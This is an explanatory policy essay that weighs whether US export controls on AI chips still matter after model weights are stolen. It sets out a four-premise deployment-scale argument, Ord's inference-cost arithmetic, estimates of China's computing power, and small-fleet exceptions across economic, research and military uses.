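# Do AI chip export controls still matter after model weights are stolen? The argument from deployment scale and its small-fleet exceptions

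## What do chip controls restrict, and what does a thief of model weights still need?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use to build and run their largest models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, defends the restrictions on national security grounds. BIS (2023) named weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance among the uses it wanted to hinder. But a finished AI model is a computer file, and an intruder in a developer's systems could copy it without obtaining any chips. Some policy analysts argue that the chip controls would keep much of their value even after such a theft, because the thief would still need a great many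 chips to achieve large economic or military effects with the model.

### The file and the machines that run it

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. In training, chips run the model on an enormous body of text and other data, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model. The chips read the weights from memory and do arithmetic with them to produce each small piece of the output. A developer pays for a training run once per model, but whoever runs the model pays for inference on every request.

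Chips can only do this quickly if the weights sit in the memory attached to them, which is 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights at one byte each would fill 1,000 gigabytes, or thirteen H100s, and would need more memory for the requests in progress. A copy is one running instance of a model, spread over as many chips as its weights and working memory need. It can serve several requests at once, but its output per second is limited, so getting more output requires another copy on another set of chips. Duplicating the file costs almost nothing, but another set of chips costs as much as the first, and the buyer may not find a seller.

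US rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. TPP adds up across chips, so regulators can use it to set a limit for one chip or for a whole data centre.

### What a thief gains and what is missing

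A thief of model weights skips the training run and the research that came before it, including the failed experiments, the choice of data and the design of the model. The thief also skips the last stage, in which developers tune a raw model to give useful answers. University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), an assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes that stage as expensive because it takes realistic prompts and human annotators. DeepSeek said it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls of the time. The Virginia assessors could not confirm the number but calculated that the company's methods could work on that hardware. A thief of finished weights does not need such a cluster for training. The thief also avoids the limits on a paying customer, who can lose an account or reach a usage cap, and can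 run the model unobserved and train it further for other purposes.

A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run them, along with electricity and buildings for the chips. The thief also needs serving software, the code that splits a model over many chips and groups requests so that the chips don't stand idle. Developers write this code for their own hardware, so a thief who stole it too would still need engineers to rework it for different chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line. Meanwhile, the developer keeps improving the model, so the thief has to train the stolen version further, steal again or fall behind.

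Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so companies that use these models are lawfully in a position like the thief's. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding platform Cursor, have used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. These companies got the weights for free, but someone still has to provide the chips to generate every answer.

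### The controls since 2022

BIS has changed the rules several times. The main steps are these:

- October 2022: BIS imposed licence requirements on exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and certain equipment for making such chips.
- October 2023: BIS extended the chip controls to more countries and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate. It also changed the technical test from the speed at which chips exchange data to performance density (performance relative to chip area), as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.
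- January 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
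- November 2026: BIS required a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

The AI Diffusion Rule hardly operated. BIS announced in May 2025, around when most companies would have had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The announcement left some doubt about which older requirements still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports that BIS resolved part of that doubt on 31 May 2026, with guidance that the 2023 licence requirement still covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

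The November 2026 rule, which took effect on 19 November, formally ended the export control on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists it among the provisions that BIS removed. It was the only item in the export rules written specifically for weights, and the chip controls have meanwhile grown. Its removal matters less for theft than it might seem, because a licence requirement restrains companies that export openly, not thieves. However, the 2025 framework also required security measures from data centres that wanted a standing authorisation to receive chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mentions cybersecurity, supply-chain and personnel requirements. BIS withdrew that authorisation too.

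The November rule mainly targeted rented computing power. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. BIS had once advised that the service of providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and calls the new rule a significant policy shift. BIS (2026) presented it more modestly, as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions. The practical effect is still to come, since data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access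 to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Two purposes

The controls serve two purposes, which their defenders often conflate. One is to prevent a rival from training a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best in existence. The other is to limit how much a rival can run any model, wherever it came from. Both have been present from the start. BIS wrote of China's wish to use advanced chips in the "development and deployment" of AI models. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first round of controls as covering chips "used to train and operationally use AI models".

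Training received more emphasis in the early years. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a legal summary of the October 2023 update, called many of the controlled technologies instrumental in training large models. In May 2025, BIS likewise warned suppliers about data centres training models for Chinese customers.

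The later rules put more weight on total quantity, whatever the chips are for. The AI Diffusion Rule gave countries allocations of TPP. The January 2026 rule let better chips into the licensing process but capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker sells for use in the United States. BIS said these conditions were partly meant to keep China's computing capabilities below those of the United States. The same rule also limits memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, which often determines how fast inference runs. The November 2026 rule counts the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies, whether they use it to train or run models. Holland & Knight note an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for users.

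The present rules suit the second purpose better than the original ones did, though none of this proves that BIS had stolen weights in mind. The drafters may just have noticed that AI companies now spend heavily on inference.

Stealing weights defeats the first purpose, at least for the stolen model, but not the second, because the thief gains no chips. The controls also still slow a thief who wants to move beyond the stolen model, because training the next one takes chips. However, the same chips can usually do both training and inference, so a company that no longer has to train its own frontier model can use its training cluster for inference. This loosens the limit on inference somewhat, by an amount that depends on the share of the thief's chips that had been used for training.

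### What is known about thefts

Few cases are known in which malicious actors stole model weights, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story of October 2026 in French translation. The story reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

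Khanna's letters warn of two dangers. He wrote that a hostile non-state group that stole an advanced model could endanger humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click. The argument from chips disputes the second claim, since a lead in AI also includes having the machines to run it on. The first claim is harder to answer with that argument, because it doesn't assume that the thief wants to run the model on a large scale.

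Few thefts of model weights are on record, but that is weak evidence that thefts are rare. The University of Virginia assessors judged it unlikely that DeepSeek had stolen weights because they found no secondary signs of theft, but they said that they had no way to determine it and that probably only the victim would notice such a theft. Victims have obvious reasons to keep quiet. The most recent official account, a joint report of 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China, sets out five findings on Chinese AI models, none of which alleges a theft of weights. The report also has a classified annex, so the public findings may not include everything the committees were told.

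The committees do allege that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This mostly means distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Politicians often call this theft too. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a bill against the practice called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the companies accused. Yet the distiller never gets the teacher's weights, only its answers to a large number of questions, and the student trained on those answers is an imitation that may fall short of the original.

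Chip controls affect distillation and weight theft quite differently. Distillation still requires training, though often at a much lower cost than the original developer paid, so limits on training chips still constrain it to some degree. A thief of weights has the original model at once and needs chips only to run it. However, the thief may need more hardware to run each copy, because the student model produced by distillation can be small, while a stolen frontier model needs as much hardware per copy as its developer designed it for. The thief could reduce that requirement by distilling the stolen model into a smaller one in private, with no developer watching for suspicious queries, but this would take some training and probably lose some ability.

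## How does the argument from deployment scale run?

Since a theft of weights leaves only the second purpose of the controls intact, the argument rests on limiting how much a rival can run. It has four premises:

1. A stolen model produces nothing until it runs on chips, and frontier-level work takes a lot of chip time.
2. Export controls hold the thief to far fewer chips than the thief could otherwise get.
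3. Large economic and military effects need more copies of the model than those chips can run.
4. Those large effects make up most of what the United States has to fear from the theft.

If all four hold, chip controls keep most of their value after a theft.

Analysts usually make this argument in a sentence or two, so the premises given here are a reconstruction. *Scaling inference*, a blog post from January 2025, is typical. It suggests that even if a state stole a frontier model, the country with more chips and power to run it might still outcompete the other.

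Different objections target different premises. Someone who expects running costs to collapse, perhaps because developers learn to fit the same abilities into smaller models, doubts premise 1. Smuggling, rented data centres abroad and Chinese-made chips all count against premise 2. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about economies and armies, and it would be false if a few hundred copies could deliver most of the gain. Premise 4 is easy to leave unstated, and small-scale misuse threatens it. For example, a handful of copies might help someone make a biological weapon. That possibility does not count against premise 3, which concerns economic output and military power in bulk, but it shows that there is something else to fear. If there is enough else to fear, premise 4 fails, and only then is it pressing to ask whether weight security has to be the main defence.

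### What a thief still pays

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, gives the fullest support for premise 1 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). For several years developers had improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. By late 2024, according to press reports that Ord cites, the leading companies were getting disappointing results from models much larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023). Meanwhile OpenAI had announced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Longer working tends to improve the answer but takes more chip time. Ord draws on earlier research suggesting that ten times as much inference on a task often improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training.

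A thief gets the benefit of pre-training without having to do it, but has to supply the compute for the extra reasoning on every request. Ord called this "bring your own compute" in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, and applied it to lawful users of open-weight models as well as spies.

He considers a scenario in which pre-training stalls at about the level of GPT-4 while the inference used for each task grows a hundredfold. Someone who steals the weights then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which had been falling by about a factor of four each year, and still has to pay for all of the inference.

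An appendix gives the arithmetic. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, d the number of questions that users ask, and I the number of tokens that the model generates per question. Leaving out constants, Ord puts the total computation over a model's life at

ND + post-training + dNI

where post-training is the later tuning. A thief escapes the first two terms and pays the third. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. With these figures, and ignoring post-training, it is simple to work out how much of the combined cost of pre-training and running the model a thief would still pay:

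| Questions asked | 1,000 tokens per answer | 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 99% |
| 1 trillion | 99% | 99.99% |

The right-hand column shows Ord's scenario of a hundredfold increase in inference, which lowers the break-even point from 10 billion questions to 100 million. Ord believes commercial frontier models usually pass break-even, so a thief who wanted to run a business like OpenAI's would save little. But a thief who asked only a million questions would avoid at least 99 percent of the cost in either column.

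Ord states this condition explicitly, saying that inference would make up most of the thief's costs if the thief means to use the model "at anything like the scale current leading models are used". In his appendix, he adds that someone with a single question could let the model generate trillions of tokens before the cost became noticeable next to that of training. He was even more cautious in a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in October 2025. There he says that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, and he makes an exception for thieves who want high performance on a small number of tasks.

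The formula probably understates what a thief saves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that most of the computing budget at AI companies goes to experiments, which the formula omits and a thief also skips. Including them would lower the computing a thief needs as a share of the developer's total, but the deployment-scale argument depends only on how many chips the thief needs to run the model, which would stay the same.

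A more serious doubt is whether the extra inference will still be needed when the model is used, or whether developers will do it during development instead. In a comment on *Scaling inference*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a model like o1 is largely meant to generate training data for its successor. The developer runs large amounts of reasoning in its own data centres, keeps the transcripts that reach the right answer, and trains the next model to reach it with less reasoning. The weights then contain some of the benefit of that earlier reasoning, so a thief who steals them gets it too.

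Ord treats this possibility as a separate scenario and illustrates it with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. During training, the program repeatedly searched many moves ahead and learned to predict the result of its own search. With search, the finished program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, it still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Someone who stole those weights could have had professional-level play with very little computation, and would have needed more chips only for superhuman play. In October 2025, nobody had yet seen developers do the same with language models, which Ord took as a reason for caution. If they manage it, premise 1 gets weaker because the same chips will support more work of a given quality, but it still has some force because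 every copy needs chips.

More recent work mostly supports the premise. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes capability as shifting to the deployment stage. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, has made models better at using extra inference, and that with enough of it a smaller model can emulate a larger one. A rival with plenty of chips could therefore take a weaker model that is free to download and make up some of the difference with more inference, without stealing anything. Chips would then matter more than the argument assumes, and stolen weights would matter less.

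### From a cost to a shortage

Ord's argument is about costs, and a high cost alone would not stop a government. For the controls to matter, chips must be hard to get even for a buyer who can afford them. This is premise 2, which does not come from Ord. In the revised version, he expects chip export controls to become less effective at containing the spread of AI. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but inference can run in many smaller data centres, so more companies can supply it and governments will find it harder to monitor.

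These positions are compatible, because spreading chips over fifty sites makes them harder to find but doesn't reduce the number the thief needs. Still, anyone who uses Ord's premise about costs has to answer his doubt about enforcement. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, which shows how much depends on enforcement. Other analysts connect inference to export controls. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, for example, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that a country short of chips can serve fewer users and run fewer AI agents.

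### A simple model of what the controls are worth

None of these authors offers a way to work out what the controls are worth for a particular use of a stolen model. The following model is not theirs, and it is deliberately crude. Let V(n) be the value to the thief of a given use when n copies of the model work on it. Suppose that the thief could run N0 copies without export controls and can run only N1 with them. For that use, the controls are worth

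V(N0) − V(N1)

which is the value that the thief loses.

If the number of copies falls from N0 = 50,000 to N1 = 500, and each copy of a large model occupies sixteen H100s, the number of chips falls from 800,000 to 8,000.

In the first case, value is proportional to the number of copies. Customer service is roughly like this, since twice as many copies can answer twice as many customers. V(500) is one hundredth of V(50,000), so the thief loses 99 percent of the value.

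In the second use, value rises up to 20 copies and then stops. Perhaps the thief wants to plan a single operation, and 20 copies can do all the useful work. Then 20 is the saturation point, the number beyond which more copies add little. V(500) equals V(50,000), so the thief loses nothing by running 500 copies instead of 50,000. If a government tightened the controls enough to cut the thief from 500 copies to 100, it would remove four fifths of the remaining value of the first use and none of the value of the second. To reduce the value of the second use, it would have to get the thief below 20 copies, or 320 chips.

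The second case is a small-fleet use, meaning one that yields most of its value on so few chips that they can be obtained despite the controls, from a single server's worth to several hundred.

Many real uses presumably lie in between. *Scaling inference* notes that each tenfold increase in the computation o1 used added about the same number of points to its score on a mathematics competition. If V(n) grew logarithmically in the same way, a cut from 50,000 copies to 500 would reduce it by about 43 percent for the thief, a substantial loss but much smaller than the 99 percent cut in copies.

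A thief with only 500 copies can also put them on the most valuable work and drop the rest. If that work is worth ten times as much per copy as everything else, the thief loses about 91 percent of the total value when 99 percent of the copies are gone. Controls on quantity therefore remove the least valuable uses first, and a careful thief may hardly miss some of them.

The hundredfold cut is also only an example, and it probably overstates the controls' effect when the thief is the Chinese state. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly sixteen times China's. Even on the generous assumption that China would have matched the United States without any controls, a use whose value is proportional to computing power loses about 94 percent of that value, and the use that saturates at 20 copies still loses nothing.

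The deployment-scale argument is a claim about the shape of V for the uses that matter most. Its defenders think that the important curves are still climbing well beyond N1. A use whose curve flattens early limits the argument's scope, because the controls are no reason to feel safe about that use. A defender therefore can't answer a worry about a small-fleet use by pointing out how many chips it takes to automate an economy. But one such use does not refute the argument, since the controls can be worth 99 percent of one use and none of another. Refuting it would take evidence that most of the important curves flatten before N1.

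V measures value to the thief, but a government deciding on export controls cares about harm to itself and others. A criminal, for example, might gain a little money from an attack that does enormous damage. The model works equally well with harm on the vertical axis, though the curve for a given use may have a different shape.

### Time

The number of copies matters less when the thief can wait. A copy-day is the work one copy does in a day. If a job splits into independent parts, n copies finish W copy-days of work in W/n days. Such a job of 10,000 copy-days takes 50,000 copies less than five hours, 500 copies 20 days, and 20 copies 500 days. All three fleets produce the same result, so if the job has no deadline, the controls only delay it.

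To finish a job of W copy-days within T days, the thief needs at least W/T copies. Finishing the same job in a month takes about 330 copies, which the thief with 500 copies can manage, but finishing it in a week takes about 1,430, which that thief can't. If the deadline were 500 days, 20 copies would be enough, and the job would be a small-fleet use.

This only holds for jobs that can wait and can be divided. Some work arrives daily and loses its value if it isn't done promptly, such as answering customers or sorting intercepted messages during a war. A small fleet never catches up with such work. Other jobs can't be divided because each step depends on the one before. More copies don't speed these up, so a large fleet has little advantage. Ord remarks that the total amount of work done per day is the same whether inference scaling leaves a developer with fewer copies or with slower ones.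 The difference does matter for a job made up of dependent steps, because the thief would much rather have one fast copy than a hundred slow ones.

A thief can face an outside deadline, as when a software company is about to fix the flaw the thief wants to exploit. Another deadline arises because the stolen model becomes outdated. According to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. A Chinese thief who took a newly released American model could therefore expect an advantage over domestic models for about that long, and for longer if the developer had not yet released it. In six and a half months, 500 copies do about as much work as 50,000 copies do in two days. This second deadline matters only to a thief who needs to be ahead of others, since one who needs a fixed level of ability, such as enough for a particular weapon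 design, can keep using the old model for years.

As inference costs fall, a thief can run more copies of the stolen model on the same fleet. *Scaling inference* put the fall at about tenfold a year, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, guessed slightly less. Ord replied that the fall must stop somewhere and that nobody knows where. The thief would get only part of the benefit, because some of it comes from better chips, which the controls restrict, and some from newer and smaller models, which the thief did not steal. Even if the thief got all of it, and a fleet able to run 20 copies today could run 200 in a year, the job of 10,000 copy-days would take about seven and a half months instead of sixteen, and would still finish after Chinese developers had caught up with the stolen model.

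## Do large economic and military effects need many copies?

Premise 3 holds that large economic and military effects need more copies than the thief's chips can run. Testing it requires estimates of how many copies an effect needs and how many the thief could run. Several analysts have estimated China's total computing power, which determines how many copies it could run.

### How many copies China could run

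In April 2026, two writers at the newsletter ChinaTalk separately estimated China's AI computing power and compared results only at the end. For *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad. He estimated that together they had the computing power of about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

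Nick Corvino counted workloads instead, in an article that ChinaTalk published the next day under the same title. He estimated that all inference in China needs about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Because chips in service are idle part of the time, he raised this to 431,000 installed, then added about 128,000 for training. He also assumed that only a fifth of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment, which again gave a total of 2.8 million. The two estimates agree less closely than this suggests, because Corvino's own range for that share is 10 to 30 percent, which puts the total anywhere from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

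At sixteen H100s per copy, as in the earlier example, 2.8 million H100-equivalents could run 175,000 copies of a large stolen model. The 500 copies in that example might suit a company or a criminal group with good connections, but a Chinese government willing to stop other work on those chips would have about 350 times as many.

Even 175,000 copies may be an underestimate. Zakaria counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure arithmetic speed, but inference often depends more on memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth. Zakaria estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, or enough to run 14,000 copies. Yet he thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 can do as much inference as one H100, these chips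 alone could run over 90,000 copies.

China also has more chips now. In ChinaTalk's November 2026 model, rented clusters amount to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is about a fifth of China's supply and a third of the computing power that Chinese developers can use to train the most advanced models. That implies a total supply of around 6 million, twice the April estimate. Part of the increase presumably comes from the new method, since in April the newsletter had put the rented share above a third. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

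### The American lead and the part that the controls explain

80,000 Hours gives no source for its sixteen-to-one ratio. It probably comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) credits IFP with calculating that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would put China about 13 months behind, and 80,000 Hours also mentions the 13 months. If so, the ratio describes training compute, and a thief could also use other chips to run a stolen model.

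Other comparisons give very different results. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five to one. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, reports Epoch AI's estimates of where new AI hardware has gone since 2022. IFP's figure is for chips made in 2026, assuming the United States exports none to China and smugglers get none through.

| Source | What it compares | United States to China |
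|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Total computing power | 5 to 1 |
| Banyan Hill, from Epoch AI | New computing power supplied, 2022 to June 2026 | over 7 to 1 |
| Heffernan, from IFP | Computing power for training | 16 to 1 |
| IFP | 2026 production, with no exports or smuggling | 21–49 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | Production of computing power | 50 to 1 |

The production ratios are the highest because China makes few AI chips and mostly uses American ones. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. A thief can run a stolen model on chips from any maker, so the lower ratios are the better guide. The Epoch figures may still overstate the American lead, since data on where chips went would presumably miss those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

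These ratios don't isolate the effect of the controls. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites public reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If these figures are right, most of the gap in computing power comes from lower spending. Without the controls, the same Chinese budget would have bought 60 percent more computing power, so a use whose value is proportional to the number of copies would lose about 38 percent of its value to the controls. The loss would be 94 percent if China would otherwise have matched the United States in computing power. Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology who testified to the House select committee on China in April 2026, blamed both the controls and limited capital for the computing shortage at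 Chinese developers.

The 38 percent figure is probably too low, though, because it rests on the assumption that Chinese companies would not have spent more if they could. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. These chips would have roughly doubled what China rents. Presumably the companies had the money or expected to raise it. A government that had just acquired the best model in the world would have even more reason to spend.

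### Serving an economy

A model has a large economic effect only if it does some of the daily work of a great many people, and the number of chips limits how much of that work it can do. Corvino's figures allow a rough estimate of this limit. He assumes that an H100-equivalent handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour, and cites OpenAI's disclosure that around 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year. A customer using exactly a trillion would keep about 143 H100s, or nine copies of the model, busy all year. A fleet of 400 H100s could serve two such customers, perhaps three. The 500 copies in the earlier example could serve about 30 if their chips were busy 55 percent of the time, Corvino's central estimate for chips in service. Reasoning models reduce the number of customers a fleet can serve because they take longer to answer. In an example Lennart Heim gave ChinaTalk,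 an answer that used to take one second may now take ten.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) observes that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run. One determined company can gather enough chips to train one good model, but that does not give every factory, bank and hospital enough chips to run it. Asia Society similarly distinguishes building a model from serving it to the world, and offers some evidence that Chinese companies struggle to serve theirs. After the developer Zhipu released its GLM-4.7 model, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of the previous daily number. DeepSeek often reports periods of degraded service. Feith's testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), adds that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called access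 to chips the major constraint on their ambitions.

This evidence is suggestive, but a start-up can also run out of servers because it has little money or because a product does unexpectedly well. American companies run short too. Amazon, which faces no export controls, says it will not have enough computing power to meet customer demand this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese executives who complain about American controls may also hope to get them relaxed.

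Events since the November rule on rented chips provide stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in Asian data centres, and a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed its next model because it had lost access to advanced chips. So chips were available to rent, but a company that wanted them could not use them. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* recounts that a source close to Moonshot, another Chinese developer, told Reuters that the company's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. These reports concern training rather than serving customers, but a company that had stolen its next model could use much of the same computing power to serve customers instead.

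### Whether adoption is the tighter limit

Some analysts doubt that a shortage of chips is what limits the economic effect of AI. Companies have to reorganise their work, connect the model to their records and learn when to trust it, which can take years. If Chinese companies are slow to adopt AI, a chip shortage might do the economy very little harm.

Some sources support this view. Corvino thinks that Chinese business software uses AI less deeply than American software, with fewer automated workflows, and he puts Chinese business demand at about 40 percent of the American level. A guest on the Future of Life Institute's podcast compared countries' ability to innovate with their ability to spread new technology through the economy, and found that China ranked much higher on innovation. But DW credits China with an edge in pricing and deployment, and Chan describes a government programme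 called "AI Plus" to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and public services. A programme like this shows what the government intends to do, and Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that people who see a Chinese advantage in AI often mistake ambitions for achievements.

The objection fits into the simple model of the previous section. If A is the number of copies for which an economy has useful work, then A is the saturation point, and the controls do not reduce the thief's gains as long as A is smaller than N1, the number of copies the thief can run despite them. Corvino's estimate of 431,000 H100-equivalents installed for inference corresponds to about 27,000 copies of a large model, while China's whole stock of chips could run 175,000. On these figures, China had enough chips in April 2026 for the work its economy was giving to AI, and the controls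 were not yet limiting economic output much.

The shortages at Zhipu and DeepSeek are consistent with this, because a country can have enough chips in total while particular companies run short. The chips are spread across many data centres and owners, some are old, and much of the stock is waiting to be installed or used in the next training run.

However, A changes over time. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If Chinese demand for inference grew at that rate, it would take up the entire April stock in about 16 months, though it would take longer to outgrow supply because supply would grow too. Adoption also depends partly on chips, since businesses don't reorganise their work around a service if they can't get an account or find it unreliable. A stolen model better than any Chinese model would also raise demand. The adoption objection therefore seems right for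 now but weak over the next several years, the period that the deployment-scale argument is mostly about.

If Chinese companies cannot absorb AI quickly, the case for weight security is also weaker, because the thief gains less economically from stealing the weights, with or without export controls.

### Research on AI

Among economic uses, the number of copies may matter most for AI research, because a country that falls behind in AI research also falls behind in later models. If the stolen model is as good as a strong researcher, a few hundred copies might seem enough, since they would be a large team by the standards of most laboratories and the thief would not have to pay them salaries.

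But most of the work in AI research is testing. A researcher, human or AI, with an idea for a better training method has to train models to find out whether it works. Epoch AI notes that companies short of computing power find it harder to run experiments, and that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Using more copies of the stolen model to generate ideas would leave more experiments waiting for the same chips.

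Training now also requires a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, and each attempt requires inference, so the developer has to run many copies. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

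More chips help with research, but with diminishing returns. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. In IFP's calculation, as Heffernan relays it, a sixteenfold disadvantage in computing power corresponds to a 13-month lag, so each halving adds roughly three months to the lag. According to 80,000 Hours, distillation helps Chinese developers as much as four times as many chips would and closes about half of the 13-month gap, which is consistent with that estimate.

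A theft would briefly close the gap completely. But the thief would have only a fraction of the chips for developing the next model, and would presumably drift back to a lag of about a year, except for whatever it could keep copying. Chip controls would therefore matter a great deal over a few years of competition in AI research, though they would only slow the thief's research, not stop it. Whether a single month's delay is serious depends on how fast the leading developers are moving and whether a lead of some months can give a country a lasting advantage.

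### Military work that grows with volume

Armies do a lot of routine work, as large companies do. Staff officers write orders and summarise reports, and logistics units track fuel, spare parts and transport for hundreds of thousands of people. Security services watch populations. More copies would do more of this work, so premise 3 might seem as well supported here as it is for the economy.

How much chip controls limit military staff work depends on who stole the model. Suppose that 100,000 staff officers each use a million tokens a day, which is heavy use for office work. At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour, this takes 125,000 H100-hours a day, or about 5,200 H100s running around the clock. It would take more chips if the officers all worked the same hours. Getting 5,200 chips would be a serious problem for a smuggler, but they are less than 0.2% of China's April stock.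 If a state puts its armed forces first, the controls will hardly limit this kind of use.

If each officer instead gets an AI agent that works continuously and occupies a whole copy, 100,000 officers need 1.6 million H100s, more than half of the April stock. The useful number lies somewhere between 5,200 and 1.6 million, but nobody knows where, and it will probably rise as agents become able to work longer without supervision. The armed forces may also have fewer chips available than the national total, because they would presumably not send secret plans to a rented cluster in Malaysia, and taking chips from Alibaba or ByteDance would have an economic cost.

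Bulk surveillance is the clearest example of a use that would need more chips than the controls allow, at least if a large general model has to do it. Corvino mentions 600 to 700 million cameras in China. Using a stolen model to examine one image per minute from each of 650 million cameras, at 500 tokens per image, would take about 24 million H100s. Zakaria cites an Epoch estimate that the leading chip designers had by then supplied computing power equivalent to 20 million H100s in total worldwide.

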